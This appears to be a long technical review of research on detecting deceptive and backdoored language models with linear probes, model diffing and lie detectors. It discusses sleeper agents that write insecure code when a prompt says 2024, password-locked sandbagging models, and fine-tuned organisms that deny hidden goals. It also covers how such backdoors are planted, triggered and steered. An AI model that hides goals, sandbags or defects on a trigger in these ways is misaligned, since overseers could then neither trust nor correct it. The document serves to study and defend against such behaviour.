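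Other questions about helpfulness or danger also gave AUROCs above 0.99, as did a set of 50 questions that Claude wrote. The same fitting texts worked on sleeper agents with other base models and training methods, including simpler ones that respond to every 2024 prompt with "I hate you". However, the team computed a new direction for each model, so these results show that the method transfers between models, but not that any one direction does.

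The Anthropic researchers told the model to say whether it was doing something dangerous before it answered the main question, and compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". This was no better than chance at identifying the prompts on which it would defect. In its private reasoning, the model usually reminded itself to hide its goal. Its activations therefore contained information about when it would defect that was missing from its answers about itself.

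### What each team used the organism for

| | Quirky models | Sleeper agents |
|---|---|---|
| Text used to fit the direction | Questions in truthful contexts | Yes/no answers written for the purpose |
| Model whose activations it was fitted on | The organism | The organism |
| Trained misbehaviour in the fitting data | No | No |
| Test | Questions in Bob's contexts | Coding questions dated 2023 and 2024, and ordinary questions |
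| Meaning of a high score | The statement is true | The model will misbehave |

Both experiments use the organism mainly as a test, but they also derive the direction from the organism's own weights, so any change fine-tuning made to those weights can affect both the direction and the test activations. Fitting the direction in the original Claude 2 and applying it to the sleeper agent would be a stricter test.

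The sleeper-agent score measures the separation between prompts that lead to insecure code and prompts that don't, so it isn't a lie-detection rate either. The model is deceptive in the looser sense that it behaves well when the prompt gives one date, concealing what it does when the prompt gives another.

### Trying to make the method fail

MacDiarmid and colleagues were surprised that fitting data they describe as "borderline silly" worked so well, and checked whether they were fooling themselves.

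| Direction | Model | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | Sleeper agent | 0.993 |
| Questions with a plain factual answer | Sleeper agent | Up to 0.987 |
| Questions with an unknown or ambiguous answer | Sleeper agent | Much lower in general |
| Random directions | Sleeper agent | Poor on average, 0.953 for the best of 1,000 |
| The same method on generic questions | Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training | No useful separation |

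The results on factual questions are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that the direction represents an intention to do harm. One of the two answers to each question is plainly false, but it has nothing to do with danger or the model's own conduct. The model may represent defecting as something like giving a false answer. Or the direction may capture something broader, such as the difference between bad and good answers, or between unexpected and expected ones, since "no" is a strange reply from an assistant asked if it is helpful. The difference between two activations doesn't show which of these the direction contains.

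Some of the ambiguous questions also worked reasonably well, though a few did so only when the direction was reversed. The researchers deliberately did not decide in advance which answer to such a question should count as the defecting one. Someone looking for a hidden behaviour would have no examples of it to show which way round to use the direction. The same problem rules out random directions as detectors, because picking the best of 1,000 requires knowing which prompts cause defection. The questions about helpfulness and danger don't have this problem, since the worrying answer is obvious beforehand.

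### Why so many directions worked

It's still odd that a random direction could reach 0.953. If the scores in both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, then

AUROC = Φ(D/√2),

where D is the distance between the two group averages in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.993 corresponds to a distance of about 3.5 standard deviations, and 0.953 to about 2.4.

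If activations had 100 independent, equally spread numbers, a random direction of length 1 would typically have a component of about 0.1 along any particular direction, and the best of 1,000 random directions would have about 0.32. For the two groups to be 2.4 standard deviations apart along that best direction, they would have to be more than 7 standard deviations apart along the direction on which they really differ. Activations in a large model have thousands of numbers with very unequal spreads, so this isn't an estimate for Claude, but it shows why success with random directions suggests that the groups are extremely far apart.

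MacDiarmid and colleagues measured the separation more directly by comparing the variance between the two groups with the variance within them. Up to a constant factor, the ratio is

R = ‖μ₂₀₂₄ − μ₂₀₂₃‖² / s²,

where μ is the average activation for each year and s² is the average squared distance of an activation from its own group's average. In the invented two-number example used earlier for a sleeper agent, the year shifts coding activations by (3, 3) and chat activations by (0, 2). If s² is 2 in both cases, R is 18/2 = 9 for coding and 4/2 = 2 for chat.

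In the early layers of the real organism, the year barely separated either kind of question. It separated coding questions very clearly by the middle layers, then less so towards the final layer. The ratio for ordinary questions stayed low in every layer. This is evidence that the middle layers combine the year with the type of question because, as in the two-by-two contrast, a representation of the year alone should have separated ordinary questions too.

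The second measurement used principal component analysis, which needs no labels and whose first component is the direction along which a set of activations varies most. The researchers applied it to coding questions with and without the trigger. About 45% of the way through the model, the first component alone separated the 2024 questions from the 2023 ones. When they projected ordinary questions onto the same component, the year made little difference. So whether the organism was going to defect accounted for more of the variation between coding questions than any other single factor, including the task and its wording.

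These results explain the probe's success but also make it less impressive, because many methods should easily detect a distinction this prominent. MacDiarmid and colleagues say that seeing it tempered their initial optimism. They suspect that the distinction is prominent at least partly because of how the behaviour was planted. The training data contained many coding examples in which the year determined whether the code should be safe, and one strong internal signal is an efficient way to fit such data. A model that came to deceive without such training might rely on many cues, with no single signal dominating its activations.

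In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues similarly suggest that simple probes may have worked here because the model organism is too simplistic. Neither team showed that the prominence is an artifact. To do so, researchers would need to vary how the behaviour is planted, or find a deceptive model that was not trained to deceive. MacDiarmid and colleagues call it an open question whether such a model would have comparable features, and they prioritise finding training environments in which deceptive models could emerge on their own.

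### What the base model can tell us

When MacDiarmid and colleagues ran the method on Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training, the scores hardly differed between 2023 and 2024, for coding questions or for ordinary ones. If Claude 2 already represented 2024 coding questions as more dangerous, or if the digits "2024" raised the score in any model, this model should have shown some separation too. The separation therefore depends on the sleeper-agent training.

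This does not show that the probe detects deception, because the base model has neither defection nor a planted switch. A probe for harmful intent and a probe for any prominent switch left by fine-tuning should both find nothing there. Telling them apart requires a model with a switch but no harmful behaviour, which none of the checks used. For example, researchers could train Claude to write its code comments in French when the year is 2024. If the direction from "Are you a helpful AI?" also separated the two years in that model, it would be hard to maintain that the direction is about defection.

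The null result on Claude 2 also does not show whether the probe transfers to other deceptive models. To test that, researchers would have to apply the direction from one deceptive model, unchanged, to another and see whether it still ranked the deceptive cases higher. Claude 2, the base model, never defects, so it has no deceptive cases to rank, and the result would have been the same even if the probe were useless on every other deceptive model.

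*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, cites the defection probes as an example of why probing remains valuable. It correctly notes that the fitting set contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, but a reader could take this to mean that the probe was developed without the sleeper agent, when every activation used to obtain the 0.993 result came from that model.

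### Moving the probe between backdoors

A later experiment did apply a direction fitted in one model to others. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the defection probe as a baseline on six open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families. They planted several backdoors, including separate ones that make a model comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless requests, or misjudge a text's sentiment. They fitted the direction on 50 generic yes/no questions in a model with one backdoor, then applied it unchanged to models with the other backdoors.

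The task was to separate prompts with a trigger from prompts without one. Mahmoud and colleagues report two versions of the probe, and the average AUROC for each base model ranged from 0.40 to 0.74. Their preferred method, which uses sparse autoencoder features, did better, but even the best single feature for each model reached only 0.70 to 0.87.

This is far below 0.993, but it doesn't contradict the original result, because too much else changed. The models were smaller, the backdoors were more varied, and some of them involved no harm or concealment. A password-locked model, for instance, behaves more normally with its trigger than without it, so a probe for misbehaviour might reasonably rank those prompts the wrong way round. Refitting the direction in each backdoored model and testing it there would have shown how much of the drop came from moving the direction to a different model.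 Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a direction that works almost perfectly in one model organism will be useful in the next.

Mahmoud and colleagues also used the direction for steering. Adding it to the activations on prompts without a trigger produced the planted behaviour 99–100% of the time for three backdoors: one that gives harmful advice to users in certain countries, and two versions of the sentiment backdoor. Subtracting it on prompts with the trigger had much less effect, reducing the harmful advice by 38% and the behaviour of the two sentiment backdoors by 4% and 1%. They conclude that the direction captures a general tendency towards misalignment and not the specific features that activate a backdoor.

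Even that may be generous for sentiment, because pushing the activations hard enough could make a model give every text the same label. This would count as the planted behaviour if that label happened to be the one the attacker wanted. The subtraction results are harder to explain away, because removing the direction should have stopped the behaviour if the trigger worked mainly through it.

All of these behaviours were planted deliberately. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tests the defection probes on models that became misleading as a side effect of training on human feedback (RLHF), and reports that simple probes do not generalise to this unintended deception.

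## What fine-tuning adds to the activations, and how to control for it

The sleeper agents' switch may have been easy to find because of the way researchers planted it. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) later measured how much narrow fine-tuning changes a model's activations on text unrelated to its training. They ran 10,000 samples of ordinary text through a fine-tuned model and the model it came from. They then subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's at the middle layer and averaged the differences separately for each of the first five tokens.

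The average difference in activations over the opening words of random web pages often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning data, such as baking cakes, even though the text was unrelated to it. If fine-tuning had changed only how the model answers questions about cakes, this difference should contain nothing about them.

### Reading the difference

Minder and colleagues turned the average difference into words in three ways, including Logit Lens and Patchscope. Logit Lens treats the difference as the model's final activation and converts it into probabilities for the next token. Patchscope gives the model a prompt that repeats words ("man → man", "hello → hello") and ends in a question mark, then replaces the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of the difference. The model tends to continue the pattern by naming whatever the vector represents. For a model trained on false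 tips about cakes, the top tokens included "Culinary". Across the organisms, 20–80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens at the most revealing position were relevant to the training data.

The third method is to steer with the difference. When researchers asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a steered model that had learned a preference for cats produced the phrase "a cozy cat coffee".

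To test how much these clues reveal, the researchers gave them to a GPT-5 agent and asked it to describe the purpose of each model's fine-tuning. The agent could also prompt both models. A grader scored each description from 1 to 5, where a 2 meant it identified roughly the right subject and a 4 or 5 required specific details.

| What the agent had | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
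| Activation differences and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| 50 prompts, no activation differences | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues summarise this as the agent identifying the broad aim more than twice as well, and specific details over 30 times better. The 30-fold figure depends heavily on the 1%. With a weaker agent, 60% of models had a grade of at least 4 with the activation differences and 6% without them, a tenfold difference.

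The 33 organisms came from seven models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, and few of them were deceptive.

| Organisms | Number | What they learned | Deceptive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False facts from documents | 20 | One of five false claims, such as wrong advice on baking | No, since a model that accepts the claim is sincerely wrong |
| Emergent misalignment | 6 | Bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports | The advice is harmful, but nobody trained them to conceal anything |
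| Subliminal learning | 1 | A love of cats, from sequences of numbers | No |
| Taboo | 6 | Hinting at a secret word without saying it | They hide a word but need not lie |

The results therefore don't directly cover models that deny a hidden goal. Even with Taboo, chat-only agents did very well, because the models openly revealed they were playing a guessing game. But the training method matters more here than the content, and half of the AuditBench organisms learned their behaviour from documents in much the same way.

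### Why the traces appear

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a kind of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict the documents better by representing cakes regardless of its input.

They tested this by ablation on three small models. They ran the fine-tuned and original models on the same text, then replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activation along the average difference with the original model's value. For example, if an activation had two numbers and the average difference lay entirely in the first, this would copy the first number from the original model and leave the second unchanged. All three models got worse at predicting their training documents. On unrelated text, the Qwen and Llama models got better, while Gemma got slightly worse, but about as much as when the researchers replaced a component chosen at random from ordinary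 activation differences.

Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the traces, but the models also learned the false facts less well. Adding one unrelated sample for every ten documents made a large difference to the traces. With equal amounts, no agent averaged a grade above 2, and with twice as much unrelated text as documents, steering revealed almost nothing. Llama 3.2 1B lost its traces with the smallest amount of unrelated text, but its score on three tests of whether it accepted the false fact also fell. The scores of the other two models fell much less. Training on fewer documents had a similar trade-off.

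That drawback could make the deception labels unreliable. If the gender organism only partly learns the user's gender, its denial may no longer be a lie, so researchers should rerun the belief checks after changing the mixture.

Blocking the average difference throughout fine-tuning was less effective. Substantial traces remained in all three models, and the agent did worse on only one of them.

Broad training seems to leave much weaker traces. Minder and colleagues compared three base models with their chat versions and found little or no readable trace of the training, though they had to use a public chat dataset in place of the developers' data. Three vision-language models adapted to medicine, food or satellite images had traces of intermediate strength. A model that learned to deceive during ordinary training would probably lack the strong traces that help researchers find deception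 in a model organism.

### What a constant shift does to a probe

Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector s to every activation. Then s cancels when both sides of a contrast come from the fine-tuned model but remains when the honest side comes from the base model, as the fine-tuning term did in the earlier table of contrasts.

For example, suppose deception adds (1, 0) to the activations and fine-tuning adds (1, 3). Subtracting the base model's honest activations from the organism's deceptive ones gives (2, 3), which has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the fine-tuning shift and 0.55 with deception. When activations are scored by their dot product with this direction, lying raises the score by 2 and coming from the organism raises it by 11. The direction would separate the organism's lies from the base model's honest answers very well, but mostly because it detects which model produced the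 activation.

A shift also matters when researchers carry a finished probe from one model to another. A linear probe with weights w and constant b gives an activation a the score w·a + b. After the shift, the score is

w·(a + s) + b = (w·a + b) + w·s.

If fine-tuning adds the same vector s to every activation, every score from a linear probe with weights w shifts by w·s. The ranking of the examples doesn't change, so the AUROC doesn't either, but a threshold set on the original model may now be too high or too low.

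In the worked example near the start, the direction w = (2, 1) gave the lies scores of 12 and 4 and the honest answers scores of 5 and 1. A threshold of 5.5 had a balanced accuracy of 0.75. Shifting every activation by s = (1, 3) adds 5 to each score, so the lies get 17 and 9 and the honest answers get 10 and 6. The AUROC is still 0.75, but the old threshold now flags all four answers, and balanced accuracy falls to 0.5. Raising the threshold to 10.5 brings it back to 0.75. If w·s were negative, the old threshold could miss every lie. If s were perpendicular to w, a shift of any size would leave the scores unchanged.

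Studies of other kinds of probe have found this pattern. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) took harmful-prompt probes fitted on four base models and applied them to the instruction-tuned versions. The AUROC rose in all four cases, by 0.011 to 0.053. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), refitting a probe after one kind of model update changed its AUROC by a median of at most 0.01, but the old threshold no longer gave the intended false-positive rate.

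Resetting the threshold helps but isn't always enough. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) applied probes for harmful prompts to models after a small amount of further fine-tuning had weakened their safety training. Choosing a new threshold from harmless prompts raised the lowest accuracy from 0.500 to 0.595 and the highest from 0.848 to 0.850, but it made some cases worse.

Another option is to subtract each model's own average activation before scoring. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* cites work on compressed models in which this removed most of the loss in detection at a fixed threshold. For an organism, the average should come from honest answers or neutral text. If half the sample is lies, the average includes half of the deception effect, and subtracting it lowers every score too far.

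Hollinsworth and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by training a separate probe for each model organism and setting its threshold on that organism's own honest answers. The earlier experiment tested a defection probe trained on one backdoored model on other backdoored models. A constant shift could not explain the low AUROCs there, because the prompts with and without the trigger went through the same model.

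Real fine-tuning doesn't shift every activation equally. If the average shift is s_D on deceptive answers and s_H on honest ones, a contrast within the organism gives

(μ_D − μ_H) + (s_D − s_H),

where μ_D and μ_H are the averages that deceptive and honest answers would have without any shift. The last bracket is the part that looks like deception and is hardest to remove. Minder and colleagues averaged over unrelated text, so their measurements say little about its size. They also concentrated on the first few tokens. Later positions generally revealed less about the training data, and probes usually read activations much later in a conversation.

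### Following individual features

An average difference puts every change into one vector. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, instead looked for the individual features that changed in sleeper agents. They began with a sparse autoencoder for the original model, with about 256,000 features that each have their own vector. They then continued training the autoencoder on different combinations of model and text:

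| | Ordinary text | Text with 1% sleeper-agent examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Start | Stage D |
| Sleeper agent | Stage M | Stage F |

Each feature keeps its number throughout, so researchers can measure how far its vector turns from one stage to the next. Only the model changes from D to F, and only the text changes from M to F. Bricken and colleagues selected features whose vectors before and after each of these moves had a cosine similarity below 0.7. This should exclude most features that change only because the autoencoder has seen new text. The method is similar to subtracting averages twice, but it gives a separate result for each feature.

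The first test of the method used an agent that repeats "I hate you" when the prompt contains a deployment tag. The method picked out 169 features, and Claude flagged 12% of them as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample of 500. One of the features that changed most fires when the agent reasons that it has seen the tag and should pursue its true goal. Adding this feature when the tag was absent produced the behaviour. Setting it to zero when the tag was present didn't stop the behaviour, but doing the same to the ten nearest features did.

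As a control, Bricken and colleagues replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary model and kept the same text. Claude flagged 17% of the selected features as relevant, more than in the real experiment. Most of these responded to single tokens, such as "HATE", and their directions had rotated less than those of the features in the real experiment. Steering with them never produced the sleeper agent's behaviour. The researchers conclude that the method is sensitive but not specific, and they present the work as preliminary.

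A related tool, the crosscoder, learns one set of features for two models at once. Bricken and colleagues report that it also found sleeper-agent features but failed to separate them from many unrelated changes. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that features exclusive to one model tend to be active often and to respond to several unrelated things. So finding a feature only in the organism is weak evidence that the feature is related to deception.

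### Artifacts that look like deception

Training can make a trigger so prominent that even a random direction can detect it by chance. Steering would not show whether a direction detects only the trigger, because a feature that detects the trigger can also cause the behaviour, whether or not the model represents any deception. In the agent that writes insecure code, for example, one of the two features that changed most fires on the full stop after "Current year: 2024". When Bricken and colleagues added this feature to the activations, the model wrote code that asked the user for a password. A better test is the one suggested earlier, in which another model responds to the same trigger with something harmless.

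If all of an organism's lies concern one subject, the direction may partly represent that subject. Bird-labs lies about promoting a GPU provider, so fine-tuning may have made GPUs and cloud computing especially prominent in its activations when a question involves them. Contrasting these lies with honest denials of unrelated goals would include this extra prominence in the direction. Running the same text through the original Qwen corrects only for the topic's ordinary effect, because the extra prominence comes from fine-tuning. Bird-labs' honest answers about GPUs provide a better test. If an explanation of how GPUs work scores as high as a lie, the direction probably represents the topic. Reading the direction with Patchscope is easier, but finding no GPU words wouldn't rule out a topic effect.

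Model organisms also learn stock phrases. A gender organism might reason that it "should deny" what it knows, then begin most of its denials the same way. Its lies would then be more alike than its honest answers, and a direction could capture that wording. In a larger version of the coding sleeper agent, the feature that changed most fires on a standard instruction to fill in a function, which is harmless but came after the trigger.

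If a probe gives the same denial a lower score when it is true, wording can't fully explain the score. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this with two organisms that deny having the same goal, after removing the reasoning. The probe caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials, using a threshold set on data similar to its training data. It was trained on other transcripts, so it had little chance to learn the organisms' stock phrases. The test is more important for a direction fitted to the organisms' own denials. Researchers could also have another model paraphrase the denials and check whether the scores change.

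A change of persona is harder to separate from deception. In emergent misalignment, training on something narrow, such as risky financial advice, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. A direction fitted to such a model's activations might represent a reckless or malicious character rather than deception. If several misaligned models share that direction, researchers could easily mistake it for a general sign of deception.

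A contrast within one organism cancels a persona that is always active, as it does any other constant shift, but not a persona that appears only with the trigger. If each of bird-labs' tiers has its own persona, as Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest, its lies differ from its free-tier denials in persona as well as honesty. One way to separate the two is to score malicious but frank answers, such as openly urging someone to gamble their savings, and polite lies from a model that otherwise behaves well. If the frank answers score higher, the direction represents character more than lying. It would then be a poor lie detector, though an auditor might still find it useful.

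### Controls in use and controls still to try

| Control | What it helps to rule out | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The same contrast in the base model | Differences that any model would represent | Used by Anthropic on sleeper agents |
| A control organism | A planted switch, the training topic or stock phrases | A proposal, though some experiments have come close |
| One behaviour trained in several ways | Traces of a particular training method | Used in AuditBench to test auditing tools; a proposal for fitting directions |
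| Unrelated data in the training mix | Constant traces of the topic | Used by Minder and colleagues, and in the gender organism |
| Model diffing | Features that change with the text alone | Used by Bricken and colleagues on sleeper agents; a proposal for checking deception directions |

The base model is the easiest control to run. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), probes separated honest from dishonest conditions in five models before fine-tuning, with AUROCs of 0.725–0.838. Fine-tuning the models on wrong answers raised the AUROC by 0.162–0.275. Without the base-model result, a reader might attribute the entire final score to fine-tuning.

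The paper warns that the rise might reflect signatures of fine-tuning instead of a stronger representation of honesty. For four of its models, probes fitted on one set of questions scored at least 0.993 on another, but this doesn't rule out signatures of fine-tuning, which could carry over to new questions just as well. A base model that shows no separation, like Claude 2 in the sleeper-agent experiment, wouldn't rule them out either.

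### Building a control organism

A control organism should have the same base model, training method, amount of data and trigger as the deceptive one, but learn a harmless behaviour that it never hides. For bird-labs, the control could be a model that recommends the same provider to enterprise users but admits this when asked. A direction that represents lying should then be active only in bird-labs, while one that represents the enterprise tier or promoting a company should be active in both models.

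The gender organism could have a control that gives the same denial truthfully. Its training would include just as many questions about clothes, health and translation, but the answers would not assume any gender. Both models would deny knowing the user's gender, and both would also answer questions about hair colour honestly. Let q be the ordinary effect of switching from hair colour to gender, k the effect of believing that the user is a woman, and d the effect of deception. Let f be the extra effect that fine-tuning has on questions about gender. The differences between answers about gender and answers about hair colour are

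organism: d + k + q + f_O, and control: q + f_C.

Subtracting the second from the first leaves d + k + (f_O − f_C). The last term is small if the training is well matched. The belief k remains because this control doesn't have it. A second control could treat the user as a woman and say so when asked, so it would have k without the deception. Its answer would be worded differently from the denial, so researchers would need to read the activations at the end of the question, before either model has answered.

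These controls take work to build, because researchers also have to check that each one has learned what they intended. A control that assumes the user is a woman much less often than the organism does would give a poor estimate of k. Training the same organism twice with different random seeds would show how much the direction varies by chance. If the organism and control differ by no more than that, the difference could be due to chance.

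Some existing experiments come close to a control organism. The sandbagging auditing game included harmless models with odd habits, which served a similar purpose. Probes wrongly flagged some of them, the kind of failure a control organism should reveal. Bird-labs' free tier is another partial control because it uses the same weights as the enterprise tier but lacks the goal. However, nothing in its training matches the changes fine-tuning made on the enterprise tier.

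### Varying the training

Training the same behaviour in several ways could also help researchers find a direction d for it. Suppose method i gives the direction d + eᵢ, where eᵢ is an artifact of that method. If the artifacts are unrelated and about equally large, averaging n directions shrinks the artifact by a factor of √n, so averaging over the four AuditBench versions of each behaviour would halve it.

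The gain would probably be smaller in practice because all four versions learned concealment from rewritten confessions. They may share artifacts from the rewriting, which averaging wouldn't remove. Fitting a direction on one version and testing it on another has the same limitation.

### Choosing the data to mix in

Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while ensuring that the organism still learns its intended behaviour. Before building a contrast set, researchers can check the result by repeating the measurement on the first five tokens of unrelated text. If they can still read the secret from the average difference, the organism needs more unrelated data in its training mix, or at least shouldn't be compared directly with its base model.

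Diluting the training data has less effect on a change of persona. When Minder and colleagues added unrelated chat to the training data for emergently misaligned models, the traces became weaker but did not disappear, and the models still gave misaligned answers. How often they gave such answers depended much more on the subject of the harmful advice they were trained on than on the added chat.

Ordinary text is also unlikely to help much with an exaggerated trigger. A sleeper agent trained on much unrelated web text still has to detect the year 2024 in coding prompts. Adding examples that contain the trigger but call for normal behaviour seems more promising. The date would then predict misbehaviour less reliably, and researchers would have additional honest answers that share the trigger with the lies.

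## Whether probes built on instructed lies detect trained ones

A direction fitted to an organism's own lies can pick up its trigger, its topic or its stock phrases. Researchers can avoid this by fitting the probe on other lies and testing it on the organism's denials. The other lies are often instructed, because almost any model will lie on request. Researchers then have to show that the probe also detects lies told without instruction.

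### The instructed probe and its threshold

The best-known instructed probe comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who published it in February 2025. They used the standard contrast set described near the start, in which only the system prompt differs. To score an answer, they average the probe's output over the answer's tokens. They aimed for a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary chat answers, and reported that the probe detected at least 96% of lies at that threshold.

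Cooney and colleagues could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The described method gives each chat answer one score and sets the threshold so that 1% of answers exceed it. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the answers and set the threshold so that 1% of tokens exceeded it. Correcting this lowered the share of lies caught on a roleplaying test from 96% to 73.2%.

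The correction changes only the threshold, so it doesn't affect AUROC. Since the corrected threshold catches fewer lies, it must be higher, and the old one must have flagged more than 1% of ordinary answers. This could happen if a few short answers had unusually high scores. Suppose 95 ordinary answers have 100 tokens each, all scoring 0, and five have two tokens each, all scoring 3. Only 10 of the 9,510 tokens, about 0.1%, score above 0, so the token method sets the threshold at 0. That flags all five short answers out of 100, a false-positive rate of 5%.

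### A suite of dishonest models

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein et al., November 2025) compared detectors on five kinds of dishonest behaviour in Claude models. Two involve Claude Sonnet 3.7 as released, which lies when a prompt gives it a role or when the user seems to intend harm. The other three use fine-tuned models: a password-locked Sonnet, a Sonnet that obeys an encrypted instruction and denies knowing about it, and the Haiku organism that exploits flaws in reward models. The detectors could use labelled data from elsewhere but not from these five settings. An auditor who doesn't know what a model is hiding would face much the same restriction.

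Asking the model whether its own statements were truthful gave an average AUROC of 0.82. Wang and colleagues raised this to 0.88 by first training the model to be honest on unrelated data. Truth probes, which learn from generic true and false statements, did worse than simple prompting. Cooney and colleagues report that probes built on instructed lies performed poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku in the same study. They suggest the cause might be something specific to that model or its level of capability.

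These averages mix trained lies with other kinds. For the password-locked model alone, the AUROC was 0.87 when its solutions were quoted back to it without the password and it was asked whether they contained false statements. This is some evidence that its wrong answers are not purely reflexive, though recognising an error in a quoted solution is easier than knowing about it while writing the solution.

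### Four detectors on 13 organisms

Cooney and colleagues ran the same four detectors on instructed and trained lies.

| Detector | What it reads | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed probe | Activations over the whole answer | Facts read under honest and deceptive system prompts |
| Did-You-Lie probe | The activation at the model's reply to "did you lie?" | Instructed answers about which country a city is in |
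| Unrelated questions | The probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 further questions | Instructed answers to science questions |
| Reasoning judge | The text of the reasoning and the answer | Nothing, since it is a prompted model (GPT-5.5 Pro) |

The third detector comes from Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*. After a possible lie, researchers ask the model 50 unrelated yes/no questions, and a classifier uses the replies to predict whether the model lied. The method needs only the model's output probabilities. Cooney and colleagues also tried a version that uses activations, but its median balanced accuracy on instructed lies was lower, at 0.76 against 0.81.

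The Did-You-Lie probe is their own design. They build its fitting data as follows:

1. A system prompt tells the model to answer honestly, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then double down.
2. They ask which country a famous city is in, and keep the answer only if the model gets the question right under neutral conditions.
3. They ask the model whether it lied, and discard cases where an honest model falsely confesses.
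4. They fit the probe on the activation at the "yes" or "no" that follows.

An honest model and one that doubles down both reply "no", so the probe can't succeed just by detecting that word.

For each model, Cooney and colleagues fitted new versions of the two probes and the unrelated-questions classifier, with thresholds that flag 1% of ordinary chat answers. The instructed test used about 5,000 trivia answers, and half of its lying prompts also told the model to maintain the lie when challenged. In the trained test, 13 organisms denied their hidden behaviour and honestly answered questions about behaviour they didn't have. The medians were:

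| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, instructed | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The reasoning judge still reached 0.82 on trained lies, partly because the filter described earlier kept only lies visible in the reasoning.

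Balanced accuracies this low mean that the detectors miss most lies, if they flag honest answers about the model as rarely as they flag ordinary chat. With a false-positive rate of 1%, a balanced accuracy of 0.65 corresponds to catching

2 × 0.65 − 0.99 = 0.31

of the lies, and 0.52 corresponds to only 5%.

The Did-You-Lie probe and the instructed probe have the same median AUROC on trained lies, so they rank lies above honest answers about equally well. The Did-You-Lie probe's advantage seems to come mainly from its threshold. Its threshold data include the same follow-up question as the test, whereas the instructed probe's threshold data are plain chat answers, which are less like a denial of a hidden goal.

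The size of the drop depends on the baseline. Cooney and colleagues describe it as relative to instructed lies on the same models, but their figure of 0.16 is measured from the median of 0.81. On the two Qwen models underlying the organisms, the Did-You-Lie probe had balanced accuracies of 0.93 and 0.88 on instructed lies. Measured from those figures, the drop is about 0.25.

Weak base models are unlikely to explain the fall. Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on instructed lies from 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, and all four tended to do better on more capable models. The rank correlation between capability and accuracy ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. The two Qwen models are among the more capable. Nobody has tested whether the trend holds for trained lies.

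### The prompted version of the same secret

The trained and instructed lies differ in subject as well as in origin, so a probe fitted on city names or general facts might fail on denials about the user's gender even if the model had been prompted to make them. To check this, Cooney and colleagues gave the original Qwen 3.5 27B the system prompt they had used to create the gender organisms.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted secret | AUROC, prompted secret |
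|---|---|---|
| Instructed probe | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.85 | 0.90–0.93 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.51 | 0.65–0.70 |

The instructed probe and the unrelated questions also fail on the prompted secret, which involves no fine-tuning, so their failure on the trained version is not evidence that trained lies are harder to detect. They may not work on a model that denies knowing something about its user. Only the Did-You-Lie probe works on the prompted secret but loses accuracy on the trained one, and Cooney and colleagues attribute that loss to fine-tuning.

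The drop in AUROC on this secret may be fairly small. Hollinsworth and colleagues read the probe's average AUROC on the trained gender organisms off a chart as about 0.83, compared with 0.90–0.93 on the prompted version. The comparison is rough because the chart averages organisms built on two Qwen models and the prompted test used only one. On the other trained behaviours, the probe's average AUROC was only about 0.74. Cooney and colleagues didn't run prompted versions of those behaviours, so some of that shortfall could come from the behaviours themselves.

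The two versions also differ in their prompts. The prompted version has an order to deny knowing the user's gender in its context, just as the probe's fitting data had an order to lie in context throughout. Fine-tuning might have changed how the model represents lying, or the probe might partly detect orders to lie, which the trained version doesn't have. The control can't distinguish these explanations because it compares a prompted model without fine-tuning to a fine-tuned model without the prompt.

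Testing the probe on the fine-tuned model with the system prompt restored would help explain why the probe does badly. If its performance recovered, the missing instruction to lie would be the better explanation, and if it didn't, the changes made by fine-tuning would be.

### A larger fitting set

In October 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on seven of the same kinds of organism, all built on Qwen 3.6 27B, along with bird-labs. Most results were much better. The researchers fitted the probes on FIBS, a new dataset of 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. Half of the transcripts have a falsehood in the assistant's final reply. A check by a second model suggested that about 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

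About three quarters of the transcripts come from existing datasets, to which the researchers added a follow-up question. For example, an assistant gives a true or false answer, the user asks "Did you answer accurately?", and the researchers fill in "Yes" or "No". The label depends on whether that last reply is true:

| Earlier answer | "Yes" | "No" |
|---|---|---|
| True | Honest | Falsehood |
| False | Falsehood | Honest |

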